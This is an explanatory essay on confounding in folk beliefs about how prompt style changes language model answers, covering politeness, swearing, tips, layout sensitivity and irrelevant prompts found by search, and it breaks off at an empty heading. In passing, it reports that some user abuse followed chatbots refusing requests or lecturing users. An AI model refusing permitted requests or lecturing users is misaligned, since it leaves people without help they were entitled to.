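# Confounding in beliefs about how prompting style changes AI model behavior

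## How a prompt feature gets credit for another feature's effect

A language model's prompt is all the text it receives before it answers, including the user's message, any earlier turns of the conversation and any developer instructions that the user never sees. Changing the prompt can change the answer, and users and researchers have formed beliefs about which changes matter, such as that politeness helps or that long prompts work better than short ones. Many of these beliefs have some basis in fact. But a prompt seldom changes in only one respect, so people may credit the feature they notice with an effect that another feature caused, a problem statisticians call confounding.

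A tenant might ask a model for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. On Monday she types "write letter to landlord re boiler" and gets a generic page. On Tuesday she types "Hello, could you please help me with a letter? The boiler broke nine days ago. My landlord only reads short, formal messages, and I need him to agree to a repair by Friday. Thank you!" The second letter is much better, and she concludes that the model works better for polite people. But her second message also stated the audience, the purpose and the deadline, and any of these could have improved the letter without the polite wording.

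Her conclusion is a folk theory, an informal causal explanation that people form of how a system works and that guides how they use it. This definition follows French and Hancock, whom *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) cites as background to its interviews. "Folk" describes the explanation, not the person who gives it, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out, so a researcher can hold a folk theory alongside a technical account of the same system. Folk theories come from practice, and *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) notes that they are often technically wrong but still shape what people do. This makes them hard to dislodge, because if the tenant now writes all her requests politely and with the same care over the details, every good answer will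 look like more evidence for politeness.

Detail is the confounder here because it varies with politeness, the supposed cause, and also affects the outcome. Detail and politeness probably went together because she had more time on Tuesday, and people with time to spare tend to write more politely and in more detail. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a primer for stroke researchers, gives a similar medical example. People who carry cigarette lighters may have more strokes, but smoking accounts for both.

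Suppose she then runs a proper test, tossing a coin to decide whether each request will be polite. Her tone no longer depends on how much free time she has, but deleting "could you please help me with" also shortens the message and turns a question into a command. An edit like this, meant to change one feature of a text but changing others as well, is a compound treatment. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every prompt edit is one to some degree, because a writer can only change a property such as politeness by changing words, and those words have other properties too. There are also many ways to be polite, and they may not all have the same effect, so "What does politeness do?" is an imprecise question. An experimenter can narrow it to one exact phrase, or test many phrases and see whether the effect holds across them.

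### An invented example with four prompts

The tenant compared a curt message without detail to a polite message with detail, but didn't try a curt message with detail or a polite one without it. The table adds these two combinations, with invented quality scores out of 100.

| | No detail | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | 60 | 78 |
| Polite | 61 | 79 |

She is comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one, and the gap is 19 points. If she credits politeness, she credits it with all 19, but the other two cells show that politeness adds only 1 point, both without detail (60 to 61) and with it (78 to 79). Its main effect, meaning the average effect of one factor over all levels of the others, is therefore 1. Detail adds 18 points to curt and polite messages alike, so its main effect is 18.

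This experiment has a factorial design, which means it tests every combination of the levels of two or more factors. It is a 2×2 design because it has two factors with two levels each.

If the polite, detailed prompt scored 89 instead of 79, politeness would still add only 1 point to a message without detail, but it would add 11 to a message with detail. The 10-point difference is the interaction between politeness and detail, which measures how much the effect of one depends on the level of the other. (Some textbooks halve this figure.) The main effect of politeness would be 6, the average of 1 and 11, although no message in the table would gain 6 points from it. If that prompt scored 77 instead, politeness would add 1 point to a message without detail and take 1 from a message with detail. Its main effect would then be zero, and a report that gave only the average would miss both effects.

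Researchers often use ablation, which takes fewer runs. They remove or add one part at a time and hold the rest fixed to see what that part contributes. This works well in the original table, where removing courtesy from the full prompt lowers the score by 1 point and removing detail lowers it by 18, the same answers that the factorial design gives. In the version with 89, removing courtesy lowers the score by 11 points and removing detail lowers it by 28. These add up to 39, but removing both lowers the score by only 29, because the 10 points that need both features are counted twice. Adding one part at a time to the bare prompt would show gains of 1 and 18 and miss those 10 points. An ablation therefore measures what a part contributes to one particular prompt, and the figure can change with the starting point.

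Redundant parts cause the opposite problem. If a prompt includes both "this is for my landlord" and "he is the owner of my flat", deleting either sentence may change nothing, even though deleting both might ruin the letter. Someone who ablates one sentence at a time could conclude that neither matters.

The factorial design handles these cases because it includes the combinations, and every answer helps estimate both main effects. Its drawback is the number of prompts it needs. Ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, while an ablation of the same ten needs 11 prompts, the full one and ten that each omit one feature. Experimenters who cannot test every combination can test a planned fraction of them if they are willing to assume that the more complicated interactions are negligible.

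### Repeated runs and more questions

The table gives each prompt a single fixed score, but a real model can respond to the same prompt with a good letter one time and a mediocre one the next. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that parallel hardware can cause answers to differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token.

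The 1-point gap between 60 and 61 would not be evidence of an effect if each number came from one answer and the score of an unchanged prompt varied by 5 points from run to run. Haase and colleagues compare judging a prompt by one answer to an error psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy. The experimenter treats one random answer as a stable property of the prompt, so the estimate of the prompt's effect includes chance variation.

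Repeating each prompt many times solves that problem. It does not solve a second one. Fifty runs of each boiler prompt would give a good estimate of how politeness affects this boiler letter, and would leave open what it does to a tax question or a piece of code. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. If an experimenter asks *n* questions and takes *K* answers to each, then

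variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance within a question / *K*) / *n*

The variance between questions reflects how much they differ in difficulty, and the variance within a question reflects how much answers to the same question differ. Extra runs per question raise *K* and reduce only the within-question variance's contribution to the estimate's error, while extra questions raise *n* and reduce the contribution of both.

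Miller considers a case where answers are right or wrong and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance within them averages 1/6. With one answer to each of 100 questions, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one) is 5 percentage points. Getting a second answer to every question reduces it to 4.1 points, while asking 100 new questions instead reduces it to 3.5. Repeating the original 100 questions, however many times, never reduces it below 2.9.

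Setting the temperature to zero does not avoid this problem. Miller shows that in a true-or-false version of the same case, the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples to 1/4. Its answers to a given question no longer vary, but the standard error for 100 questions is back at 5 points.

The 2.9-point floor matters only if the experimenter wants to generalize beyond the 100 questions she tested. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If she only cares about those 100 questions, she can repeat them until the error is as small as she likes. But a claim such as "politeness improves answers" is about the wider population, so she needs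 more questions to reduce the error below the floor.

A researcher comparing two versions of a prompt should test both on the same questions and compare the scores question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends this paired comparison for testing one model against another. It also works for prompts, because a hard question lowers both scores and most of its difficulty cancels out of the difference. The researcher should also sample different wordings of each version. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counts questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs as separate sources of variance, and more of one does not make up for too few of another. For example, ten thousand questions that all open with the same "could you please" are a good test of that phrase but provide only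 weak evidence about politeness in general.

### Four sources of error

Collecting more answers of the right kind reduces chance variation but not four other errors. A larger experiment with the same flaw only narrows the margin of error around the wrong conclusion.

One way this happens is that a single edit changes several features. In the invented table, the 18 points credited to detail are the combined effect of adding an audience, a purpose and a deadline, and of the extra length that came with them. A factorial design separates the effects of only those factors that the experimenter chose to vary separately. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common setup in which the experimenter varies only the instructions and holds fixed the model, the task input, the output format and the decoding procedure (the rule for picking tokens). This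 setup can trace a change in behavior to the instructions as a whole, but finding the responsible feature takes further edits.

Circumstances can also change a user's style. A user may turn curt after a third failed attempt, when the task has proved hard and the prompt already contains three bad answers. Curt messages would then go along with poor results in that user's chat history even if tone had no effect. Medical researchers call this pattern confounding by indication, in which the reason for prescribing a drug is itself tied to the outcome (*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, 2026). If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug can look harmful. With prompts, an experimenter can avoid this confounding fairly easily by copying a conversation up to one point and continuing it in two different tones. Someone who has only past chats has to look instead for cases where the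 tasks and earlier turns were alike.

A third error comes from models' general sensitivity to wording, since almost any edit can change some answers, even if it preserves the meaning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing "please" changes the answers to 12 questions in 100, and a harmless rewording of the same prompts changes 11. Most of the apparent effect of politeness could then be due to this general sensitivity. Yang and colleagues propose this kind of rewording as a standard comparison and liken it to a placebo. They try to match its size to that of the edit under test, because an edit that replaces more words will probably change more answers. Rerunning the original prompt unchanged is a separate check that measures how often answers differ by chance, and the rewording then shows how much any change of words adds to that. Only the targeted edit's effect beyond that of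 the rewording might be due to politeness, and even that may come from something else in the edit.

The last error comes from how the experimenter scores the replies. A polite prompt may draw a warmer reply, and a human grader may give it a higher mark for the same content. Many tests use a program that looks for a letter in a set position in each answer, so if a prompt leads the model to write a full sentence, the program may mark a correct answer wrong. Messing warns that changing the output format can affect this step and even change what the test measures. Better control of the prompt does not fix scoring errors, because they occur after the model has answered. The experimenter has to read a sample of the answers that the program marked wrong, and score the whole set a second way to see whether the difference between the prompts remains.

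## What people conclude from their own conversations

Most people who use chatbots never compare two prompts under controlled conditions. They form their beliefs from their own chats and other people's advice. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) recorded how this happens in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*. They watched and interviewed 20 people, recruited at King's College London, who used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in a browser sidebar. Each participant thought aloud while looking up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and then planning a weekend visit to a city. The researchers chose students who knew other chatbots but were new to Copilot, which shortened the introduction and kept first reactions to chatbots in general out of the results.

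Almost every participant had a strategy for writing prompts, but no strategy dominated and many conflicted. Some described what they wanted as fully as possible because they believed a more detailed prompt produces a more detailed answer. Others kept their requests short and direct, or split a task into several small prompts, because they believed Copilot misses details in long ones. Some also wrote as they would to a person, on the theory that the system responds like one.

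The beliefs that detail helps and that length hurts lead to opposite advice, but both could be true. Adding a sentence to a prompt usually adds information and always adds length, so the information could help while the length hurts. Which effect is larger may depend on the task. A user who sees only the combined result in her own chats cannot separate the two effects, and two users with different tasks could find plenty of support for opposite rules.

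### Learning by trial and error

Participants learned their strategies mainly by trial and error. Some also picked up ideas from friends and social media. One had searched several times for prompts to copy, and recommended telling ChatGPT to assume it is an expert before asking it to read a paper. Nobody mentioned guidance from chatbot companies.

Trial and error can mislead people about which wording works better, because they tend to reword a request only after a bad answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a good answer 70% of the time however the user words her request. She sends 100 requests and rewords the 30 or so that get a bad answer. About 21 of the reworded requests then get a good answer, but about as many would have if she had sent the same words again. She also never sees the new wording get a worse answer than the original, because she doesn't reword requests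 that got a good one.

She could discover this by resending a failed prompt unchanged. But Seymour and colleagues found a common belief that would discourage her from trying. Participants thought that repeating a question later would get the same response, provided that Copilot's sources had not changed, and that rephrasing it would get a different one. In fact, Copilot picks words partly at random, so the same question often gets a different response. A person who doesn't expect this will naturally credit any improvement to the new phrasing. Participants also tended to blame themselves when Copilot failed, and thought that a more specific or otherwise better prompt would have worked. That explanation is hard to disprove because there is always another prompt that the user didn't try.

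Seventeen of the 20 participants were women, their average age was 25, and the researchers recruited all of them at one university. The interviews are good evidence that people hold conflicting beliefs and of how they formed them, but they can't be used to estimate how common each belief is. The researchers also didn't measure which strategies got better answers.

A user who keeps a tally of good and bad answers also has to notice when an answer is bad. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It labeled 62,557 of them as containing some kind of failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of the conversations were a single request and reply, so the user had no later turn in which to complain. In longer conversations with a failure, 50%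 had no overt sign from the user.

A user who says nothing may still have noticed the problem, since some people just leave. But in one pattern that Potts and Sudhof describe, the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. If a prompting style makes answers sound more confident, a user could count more successes with it even though no more of the answers are right. Potts and Sudhof had four later models answer 2,000 of the single requests. They failed much less often, so a user today would have fewer errors to miss.

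### The report on swearing

In November 2026 the analytics company Searchable published a report on how Americans talk to chatbots, including how they complain. Its finding that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted one made headlines, as in Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026). NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) gives Searchable's figure as 33% in the past year, and also quotes its finding that 19.1 of every 10,000 words Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were derogatory.

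Searchable drew on 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news story that also quotes two Searchable managers on what happened after complaints. By the end of the conversation, the chatbots had fixed the problem in 31% of complaints with swearing and 41% of calm ones. They never fixed it in 35% of complaints with swearing and 24% of calm ones. That leaves about a third of each group in neither category, perhaps because the chatbot fixed part of the problem or the user gave up before the outcome was clear. (A Taiwanese story by 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, gives 24% and 35% as the success rates with and without insults, which looks like a mix-up with the failure rates.)

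Complaints with swearing were associated with outcomes about 10 percentage points worse, but much of the coverage treated the swearing as the cause. The headline of *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* (Caddy, 2026) suggested that rudeness "could be making its answers worse". NEWStalk 870 told readers that a chatbot's performance degrades if they are abusive, and the summary of 24 Канал's story claimed that research had proved a direct negative effect on the correctness of answers.

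Searchable's data cannot support that conclusion. 葉 reports that Searchable found 52% of the abusive messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or made-up answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after it had refused a request or lectured the user. In at least these cases, something had gone wrong before the user swore.

Searchable avoided the crudest version of this problem by comparing complaining users who swore with complaining users who didn't. Both groups had presumably met at least one failure, whereas a comparison with users whose chats were going well would almost certainly have made swearing look harmful. But the groups may have differed in the number and kind of failures they met. If swearing tends to come after several failed attempts, the problems that remain by then are mostly hard for the chatbot, whatever the user's tone.

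Calm complaints may also contain more information. As 24 Канал words it, the Searchable managers described their comparison group as calm and *clear* corrections. A chatbot can learn what to change from "The meeting was on Tuesday, not Thursday", but not from "this is useless" followed by an insult. If the swearing complaints were vaguer on average, vagueness would explain some of the 10-point gap. This is the same mistake the tenant made about politeness and detail, except that the company compared millions of messages. The advice published with the figures fits this reading fairly well. NEWStalk 870 lists three rules for better answers, none of which requires the user to be nice: starting a new chat when the old one is going in circles, skipping any preamble, whether polite or rude, and saying exactly what went wrong.

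People who swear may also differ from people who don't. Men used 33% more derogatory language than women, and users aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24. If these groups also bring different tasks to a chatbot, its responses to swearing and to calm complaints will differ because the tasks differ.

The models' own language shows a similar pattern. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes Connor Frank, who wrote a report on the subject for the testing company Vals: "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves." It seems natural to treat this swearing as a symptom, and few people would expect a model to get unstuck if its developer merely blocked the words. Users' swearing can also be read as a symptom.

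### An invented example with no effect of swearing

Success rates can differ between chats with and without swearing even when swearing has no effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Users bring a chatbot 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. It solves 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, whatever the user's tone. Users swear during 5% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones. The chatbot therefore solves about 57% of the tasks during which users swear and 72% of the rest, because more of the tasks with swearing are hard.

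| | Tasks with swearing | Solved | Tasks without swearing | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 (90%) | 950 | 855 (90%) |
| Hard | 250 | 125 (50%) | 750 | 375 (50%) |
| All | 300 | 170 (56.7%) | 1,700 | 1,230 (72.4%) |

The bottom row shows a success rate of 56.7% with swearing and 72.4% without it, a gap of almost 16 points. Tone makes no difference within either the easy or the hard row, so the whole gap comes from the mix of tasks. Hard tasks make up 250 of the 300 with swearing (83%), but only 750 of the 1,700 without it (44%).

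Confounding can even hide a benefit. Suppose that swearing raised the chance of success by 5 points on every task, to 95% for easy ones and 55% for hard ones. The overall success rate with swearing would then be 61.7%, still well below 72.4%. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that swearing hurts, even though it helped on every task. The figures from Searchable are therefore compatible with swearing having a harmful effect, no effect, or a modest benefit.

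Comparing tasks of equal difficulty removes the problem in the table, but only because the table labels every task correctly. Real conversations have no labels, so a person or a model has to judge how hard each task was. Suppose the judge gets one task in five wrong, calling 200 of the easy tasks hard and 200 of the hard tasks easy. Among tasks the judge calls easy, the success rate is 67.8% with swearing and 83.4% without. Among those it calls hard, the rates are 51.9% and 59.6%. The average gap is still almost 12 points, so a judge who is right 80% of the time removes only about a quarter of the false effect. An analyst who reports that a gap "remains after controlling for difficulty" has to show that the measure of difficulty is accurate.

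### Better evidence about tone

Researchers who have only past conversations could look at the user's tone before the first failure, since the chatbot's later mistakes cannot have caused it. Other confounders could remain, because a user might open rudely after an earlier chat about the same problem went badly, or because she is in a hurry and will also leave out details. The researchers could therefore also match conversations on the task, the number of earlier failures and the information in the complaint.

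Random assignment would be better than either. An experimenter could copy a conversation several times and continue each copy with either a calm or a rude complaint, chosen at random, keeping the correction the same. Researchers have run controlled tests of rudeness, but mostly on exam-style questions rather than complaints in the middle of a conversation.

An experiment of this kind would still cover only the failures that people complain about. In the longer ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, users gave no sign of half the failures. Some users may complain about every small slip, while others put up with several errors and complain only when angry. The calm group would then contain more small slips, which are easier to fix.

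### Vague requests and trouble

Users often hear that they get poor answers because their requests are vague. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the largest-scale evidence relevant to this claim, drawn from a random sample of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations between April 25 and May 9, 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a language model score each conversation on 17 characteristics and gave the researchers totals for groups of similar conversations.

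They found friction, their term for points where the collaboration goes awry, in 49.7% of conversations. They attribute it to failures by both the user and the model that compound each other. They also found that users state most requests loosely. On a precision scale from 1 (vague, high-level goals) to 5 or 6 (the paper gives both), the most common score was 2 and the average was 2.74. On a separate scale for how far users break a task into steps, 41% of conversations got the lowest score, which means the user asked for everything at once.

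Vague requests and friction are both common, so they would often occur together even if they were unrelated. If, hypothetically, 70% of conversations contained a vague request and friction occurred at random in half of all conversations, then about 70% of the conversations with friction would contain a vague request. A reader who saw only the conversations with friction might think that vagueness explained most of them. To look for a link, the reader would need to compare how often friction follows vague requests with how often it follows precise ones.

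Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of vagueness, because people write differently when more is at stake. Shao and colleagues sorted tasks into four levels, from private ones with no lasting consequences to irreversible ones with major legal, financial or public impact. From the lowest level to the highest, the average score for precision rose by 21% and the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4. More can go wrong in a longer conversation. The researchers also found that productive friction, the kind that leads to clarification or learning, was concentrated in high-stakes, nonroutine work such as drafting legal documents and debugging software. Precise requests could therefore go along with more friction because people take more care over difficult work. This bias would make the folk theory look weaker and could hide a real benefit of precision.

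Friction may also lead users to write more precisely. The model gave each conversation one score for precision, so the score could reflect what the user wrote after the trouble as well as before it. Users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, and an obvious way to do so is to say more exactly what they want. Someone who starts with a vague request, gets a poor answer and then explains herself at length might get a high score for precision. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot follow what happens within a conversation because their data are grouped.

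The scores also deserve some caution. For each characteristic, the researchers labeled ten conversations from a public collection by hand and compared their labels with the model's. At first the two agreed 56% of the time. The researchers then revised the model's instructions until it agreed with them on every sampled conversation. Because they revised and checked the instructions on the same conversations, the perfect agreement is weak evidence that the model labeled the other quarter of a million accurately. Giving a chatbot the facts it needs can still help, since a letter about a boiler cannot mention a deadline that the tenant never stated. But the data don't show how much of the trouble in ordinary conversations users could avoid by being more precise.

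### December and the promised tip

Some users do run tests and post the results, as with two claims from December 2023. At the time, many users were complaining that ChatGPT had become lazy and was leaving work unfinished. Some suggested that it had learned from human writing that people slow down before the holidays, and was doing the same. Users could test this idea because ChatGPT's developer instructions included the current date.

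On December 11 the developer Rob Lynch posted a test on X. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task repeatedly, changing only whether the date in the developer instructions was in May or December. The 477 answers for each month averaged 4,298 in length with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, a drop of about 5%. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance if the date had no effect on that prompt. The researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce the result with a smaller sample and found no significant difference.

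Arawjo's failure to reproduce the result weakens the claim but does not refute it. Lynch's averages and reported p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the date had no effect) can be used to estimate how much the answers varied in length. Given that variation, if the true effect were as large as Lynch measured, a test with 100 answers for each month would find a significant difference only about two times in three. The design of Lynch's test is a more serious weakness. He used only one task, so his 954 answers are good evidence about that task but very little evidence about ChatGPT's work in general. He also compared only two months. If April and October differed as much as May and December, the model's general sensitivity to small changes in wording would explain the result, rather than anything about the holidays. Also, a shorter program is not necessarily worse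 or less complete.

The claim about tips had appeared ten days earlier. An X user who posts as thebes asked GPT-4 Turbo for the code of a simple image-recognition network and added that there would be no tip, a $20 tip for a perfect solution, or a $200 tip for one. Compared with the plain request, the answers were 2% shorter when the model was told there would be no tip, 6% longer with the $20 offer and 11% longer with the $200 offer. The steady progression helped make the post convincing, but each figure was an average of only five answers. In Lynch's test, the length of individual answers typically varied by about 15% of the average. If the same was true here, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 9 or 10% between two averages of five. The test again measured length, but the advice that spread from it was about quality.

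In 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran a much larger test, reported in *Prompting Science Report 3*. They added threats and tips of up to a trillion dollars to difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and engineering. That May, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. In general, neither tips nor threats had a significant effect on accuracy. These results count against the popular advice, but they don't show whether a tip makes a program longer, because multiple-choice questions don't call for long answers.

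The Wharton researchers also found that a tip or a threat could considerably raise or lower accuracy on individual questions, but they could not predict which. So a user who tries a tip on one problem may see a real improvement, and may even see it again when she repeats the test, but she would be wrong to expect the same tip to help with her next problem.

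## Layout changes and irrelevant sentences that move test scores

The tips and threats in the Wharton tests changed the answers to individual questions unpredictably, and much smaller edits can do the same. Adding a space or removing a colon can change whether a model answers correctly, even though the prompt still means the same thing. Researchers call this effect of wording and layout "prompt sensitivity".

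### Early results on layout and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested layout separately from wording. They wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts for the same question. In a prompt with parts labeled "Passage:" and "Answer:", for example, the rules can change the capitalization, the punctuation after each label, the spacing between the parts or the numbering of the options. The solved examples in the prompt stayed the same. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, all of which newer models have since replaced.

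For each of 53 tasks, the researchers drew ten layouts at random and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest with LLaMA-2-13B was 76. In one example, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. But users can't learn a general rule from these results. Lower-case labels scored 10 points higher than capitals on one task, while capitals scored 7 points higher than ordinary labels on another. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as they would expect if the scores came in random order. Improving a layout step by step may therefore work little better than trying layouts at random.

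The gap between the best and worst layouts also grows as researchers test more layouts. Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing 20 instead of 10 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Chance also contributes to the gap. If ten equally good layouts were each tested on 1,000 questions, the best and worst scores could differ by up to 5 points on average, depending on how often the layouts succeed on the same questions. Chance might therefore explain a good part of the median gap, but not a gap of 76 points.

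Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instructions instead. They tested 16 small open models, including Flan-T5, Alpaca and Vicuna, and ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-3.5 Turbo. For most tasks, a language model wrote a couple of hundred paraphrases of each instruction, and a person removed the faulty ones. One edit added quotation marks around the two words in a question that asked which word was longer. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 4% to 70% with one phrasing of the question and lowered it from 55% to 24% with another.

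Model rankings changed as well. On one task, the model T0pp came first of 11 under one wording and ninth under another. On 15 of 25 tasks, the researchers found two wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. With 175 wordings there are more than 15,000 pairs, so the most extreme pair is a poor summary. Kendall's *W* is a better one. It is 1 if every wording ranks the models identically and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder ones. The prompts for the harder tasks included an example of the expected answer format, which may have made the rankings steadier, but the two sets of tasks also differed in content and in the number of models.

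### How much of the effect comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the way researchers score the answers. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted whichever permitted answer the model gave the highest probability as its choice, so the model did not have to write anything. This method can fail when the prompt asks for a sentence. One prompt in *Flaw or Artifact?* tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" and then name its choice, so a model that obeys will start with "I". The probability of "B" as the first word may then be a poor guide to which option the model would name. Other tests compare a written answer with the answer key word by word, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit if the key has "50 years".

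Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions. Besides the usual scoring, they had a second language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. They also tried two older models. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across templates, in percentage points, which is roughly how far a typical template falls from the average. The figures for Gemma-2 come from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

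| Model | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

A lenient judge could hide real differences between templates, so the researchers had three students mark 3,600 of the answers, and the students mostly agreed with the judge. On mathematics problems, accuracy was also about as stable when a carefully written program that recognizes equivalent expressions scored the answers as when the judge did.

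The 76-point gap appeared in the Llama-2 family, so the scoring method may explain much of that earlier result. The evidence is indirect, because Hua and colleagues used a version trained for chat and did not rescore the original answers. Scoring did matter in the earlier data, where Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when a program matched the start of the written answer, but only 11% did when it compared probabilities.

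Some sensitivity remained even with the judge. Among the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the order of similar models still depended heavily on the template. By the students' marks, 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates, and the other 27% were right under some and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 48%.

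Average accuracy can stay steady despite these changes because gains and losses can cancel. If a rewording corrects five answers and spoils five others, accuracy stays the same but ten answers have changed. The flip rate, which is the share of items whose answer changes after an edit, matters more than average accuracy to a user who has only one question. Scoring problems can also have practical consequences. A company whose software reads only the first letter of each reply will lose correct answers when the layout changes, and answer format causes similar problems in some safety tests.

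### Effects in models of 2025 and 2026

In newer models, template changes tend to affect average accuracy by much less than the famous 76 points. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation across templates on ARC-Challenge was 0.5 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from 2025. Gemini's figure fell to 0.5 when Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge instead of Gemini, so some of this small variation depended on the scoring. Both models got over 95% of the questions right, which left little room for a better template to help.

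*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and three other models on multiple-choice questions about regional Chinese expressions, varying the added instructions rather than the layout. Telling the models to act as an expert raised average accuracy by 1.1 to 3.9 points, depending on the region. It helped in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region, while instructions to reason in set steps helped in 14, close to the half expected by chance. The researchers warn that such gains may reflect better parsing of the answers or a shift in which options the models favor, rather than better use of regional knowledge. Comparing the gains with the effect of an irrelevant instruction of similar length would make them easier to interpret.

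### Irrelevant prompts chosen by search

Irrelevant instructions can have large effects if someone searches for the right ones. In *Spurious Prompts* (May 2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues searched for prompts that seem unrelated to the task but still improve the answers. A language model wrote 24 candidates, often about rituals, archives or lighthouses, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The researchers scored the rest on training questions, kept the best five and had the model write 24 variations on them. After three rounds of variations, they picked the winner from the leading candidates using a separate validation set. For one model, the winning prompt for arithmetic problems described an archivist who burns each question until a single symbol survives.

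The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions. The first column is for the best of seven general-purpose prompts, such as one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The last column is for PromptWizard, a program that searches for prompts suited to the task.

| Model | Best general prompt | Irrelevant prompt | PromptWizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 42.7% | 39.6% |
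| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 37.7% | 34.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 73.2% | 68.0% |

The irrelevant prompts scored 8 points higher than the best general prompt on OLMo and 13 points higher on the larger Qwen model, but they produced no gain on the two smallest models.

A prompt that wins a search may have scored well partly by luck. Suppose 96 prompts each have a 60% chance of producing a right answer to any question. If an experimenter tries each prompt on 100 questions, the luckiest will probably score about 72%, but its expected score on new questions is still 60%. Batorski and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the winners on questions that the search had not used.

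Held-out questions give a fair estimate of how well the winning prompt works, but they don't show that irrelevant prompts work well in general. The search compared 96 candidates for each model and set of questions, while most of the general-purpose prompts had a single fixed wording. The main comparison also lacks two useful baselines, the question with no added prompt and an irrelevant prompt picked at random, so the 13 points don't measure how much an ordinary irrelevant sentence helps.

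Many of the irrelevant prompts also contained relevant instructions, telling the model to be brief, to name only one thing and to put its result after the words "Final answer". These instructions could matter because the software cut off every reply at 256 tokens, perhaps 200 words. Several of the general-purpose prompts ask for plans or long reasoning, so a model following them might run out of space before it reached an answer. Batorski and colleagues did not test this explanation, but some of their results fit it. The larger Qwen model gained 9 points on arithmetic problems, which take several steps, and nothing on OpenBookQA, a set of simple science questions. On graduate-level science questions, the same model scored 55% with prompts made mostly of gibberish, 54% with the readable irrelevant prompts and 41% with the best general one. The gibberish prompts had no story but kept a few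 plain commands, such as to answer with one letter. Brevity does not explain every result, though, because the winning prompt for harder mathematics problems told the same model to describe a scribe's candlelit room.

### The ablation of an irrelevant prompt

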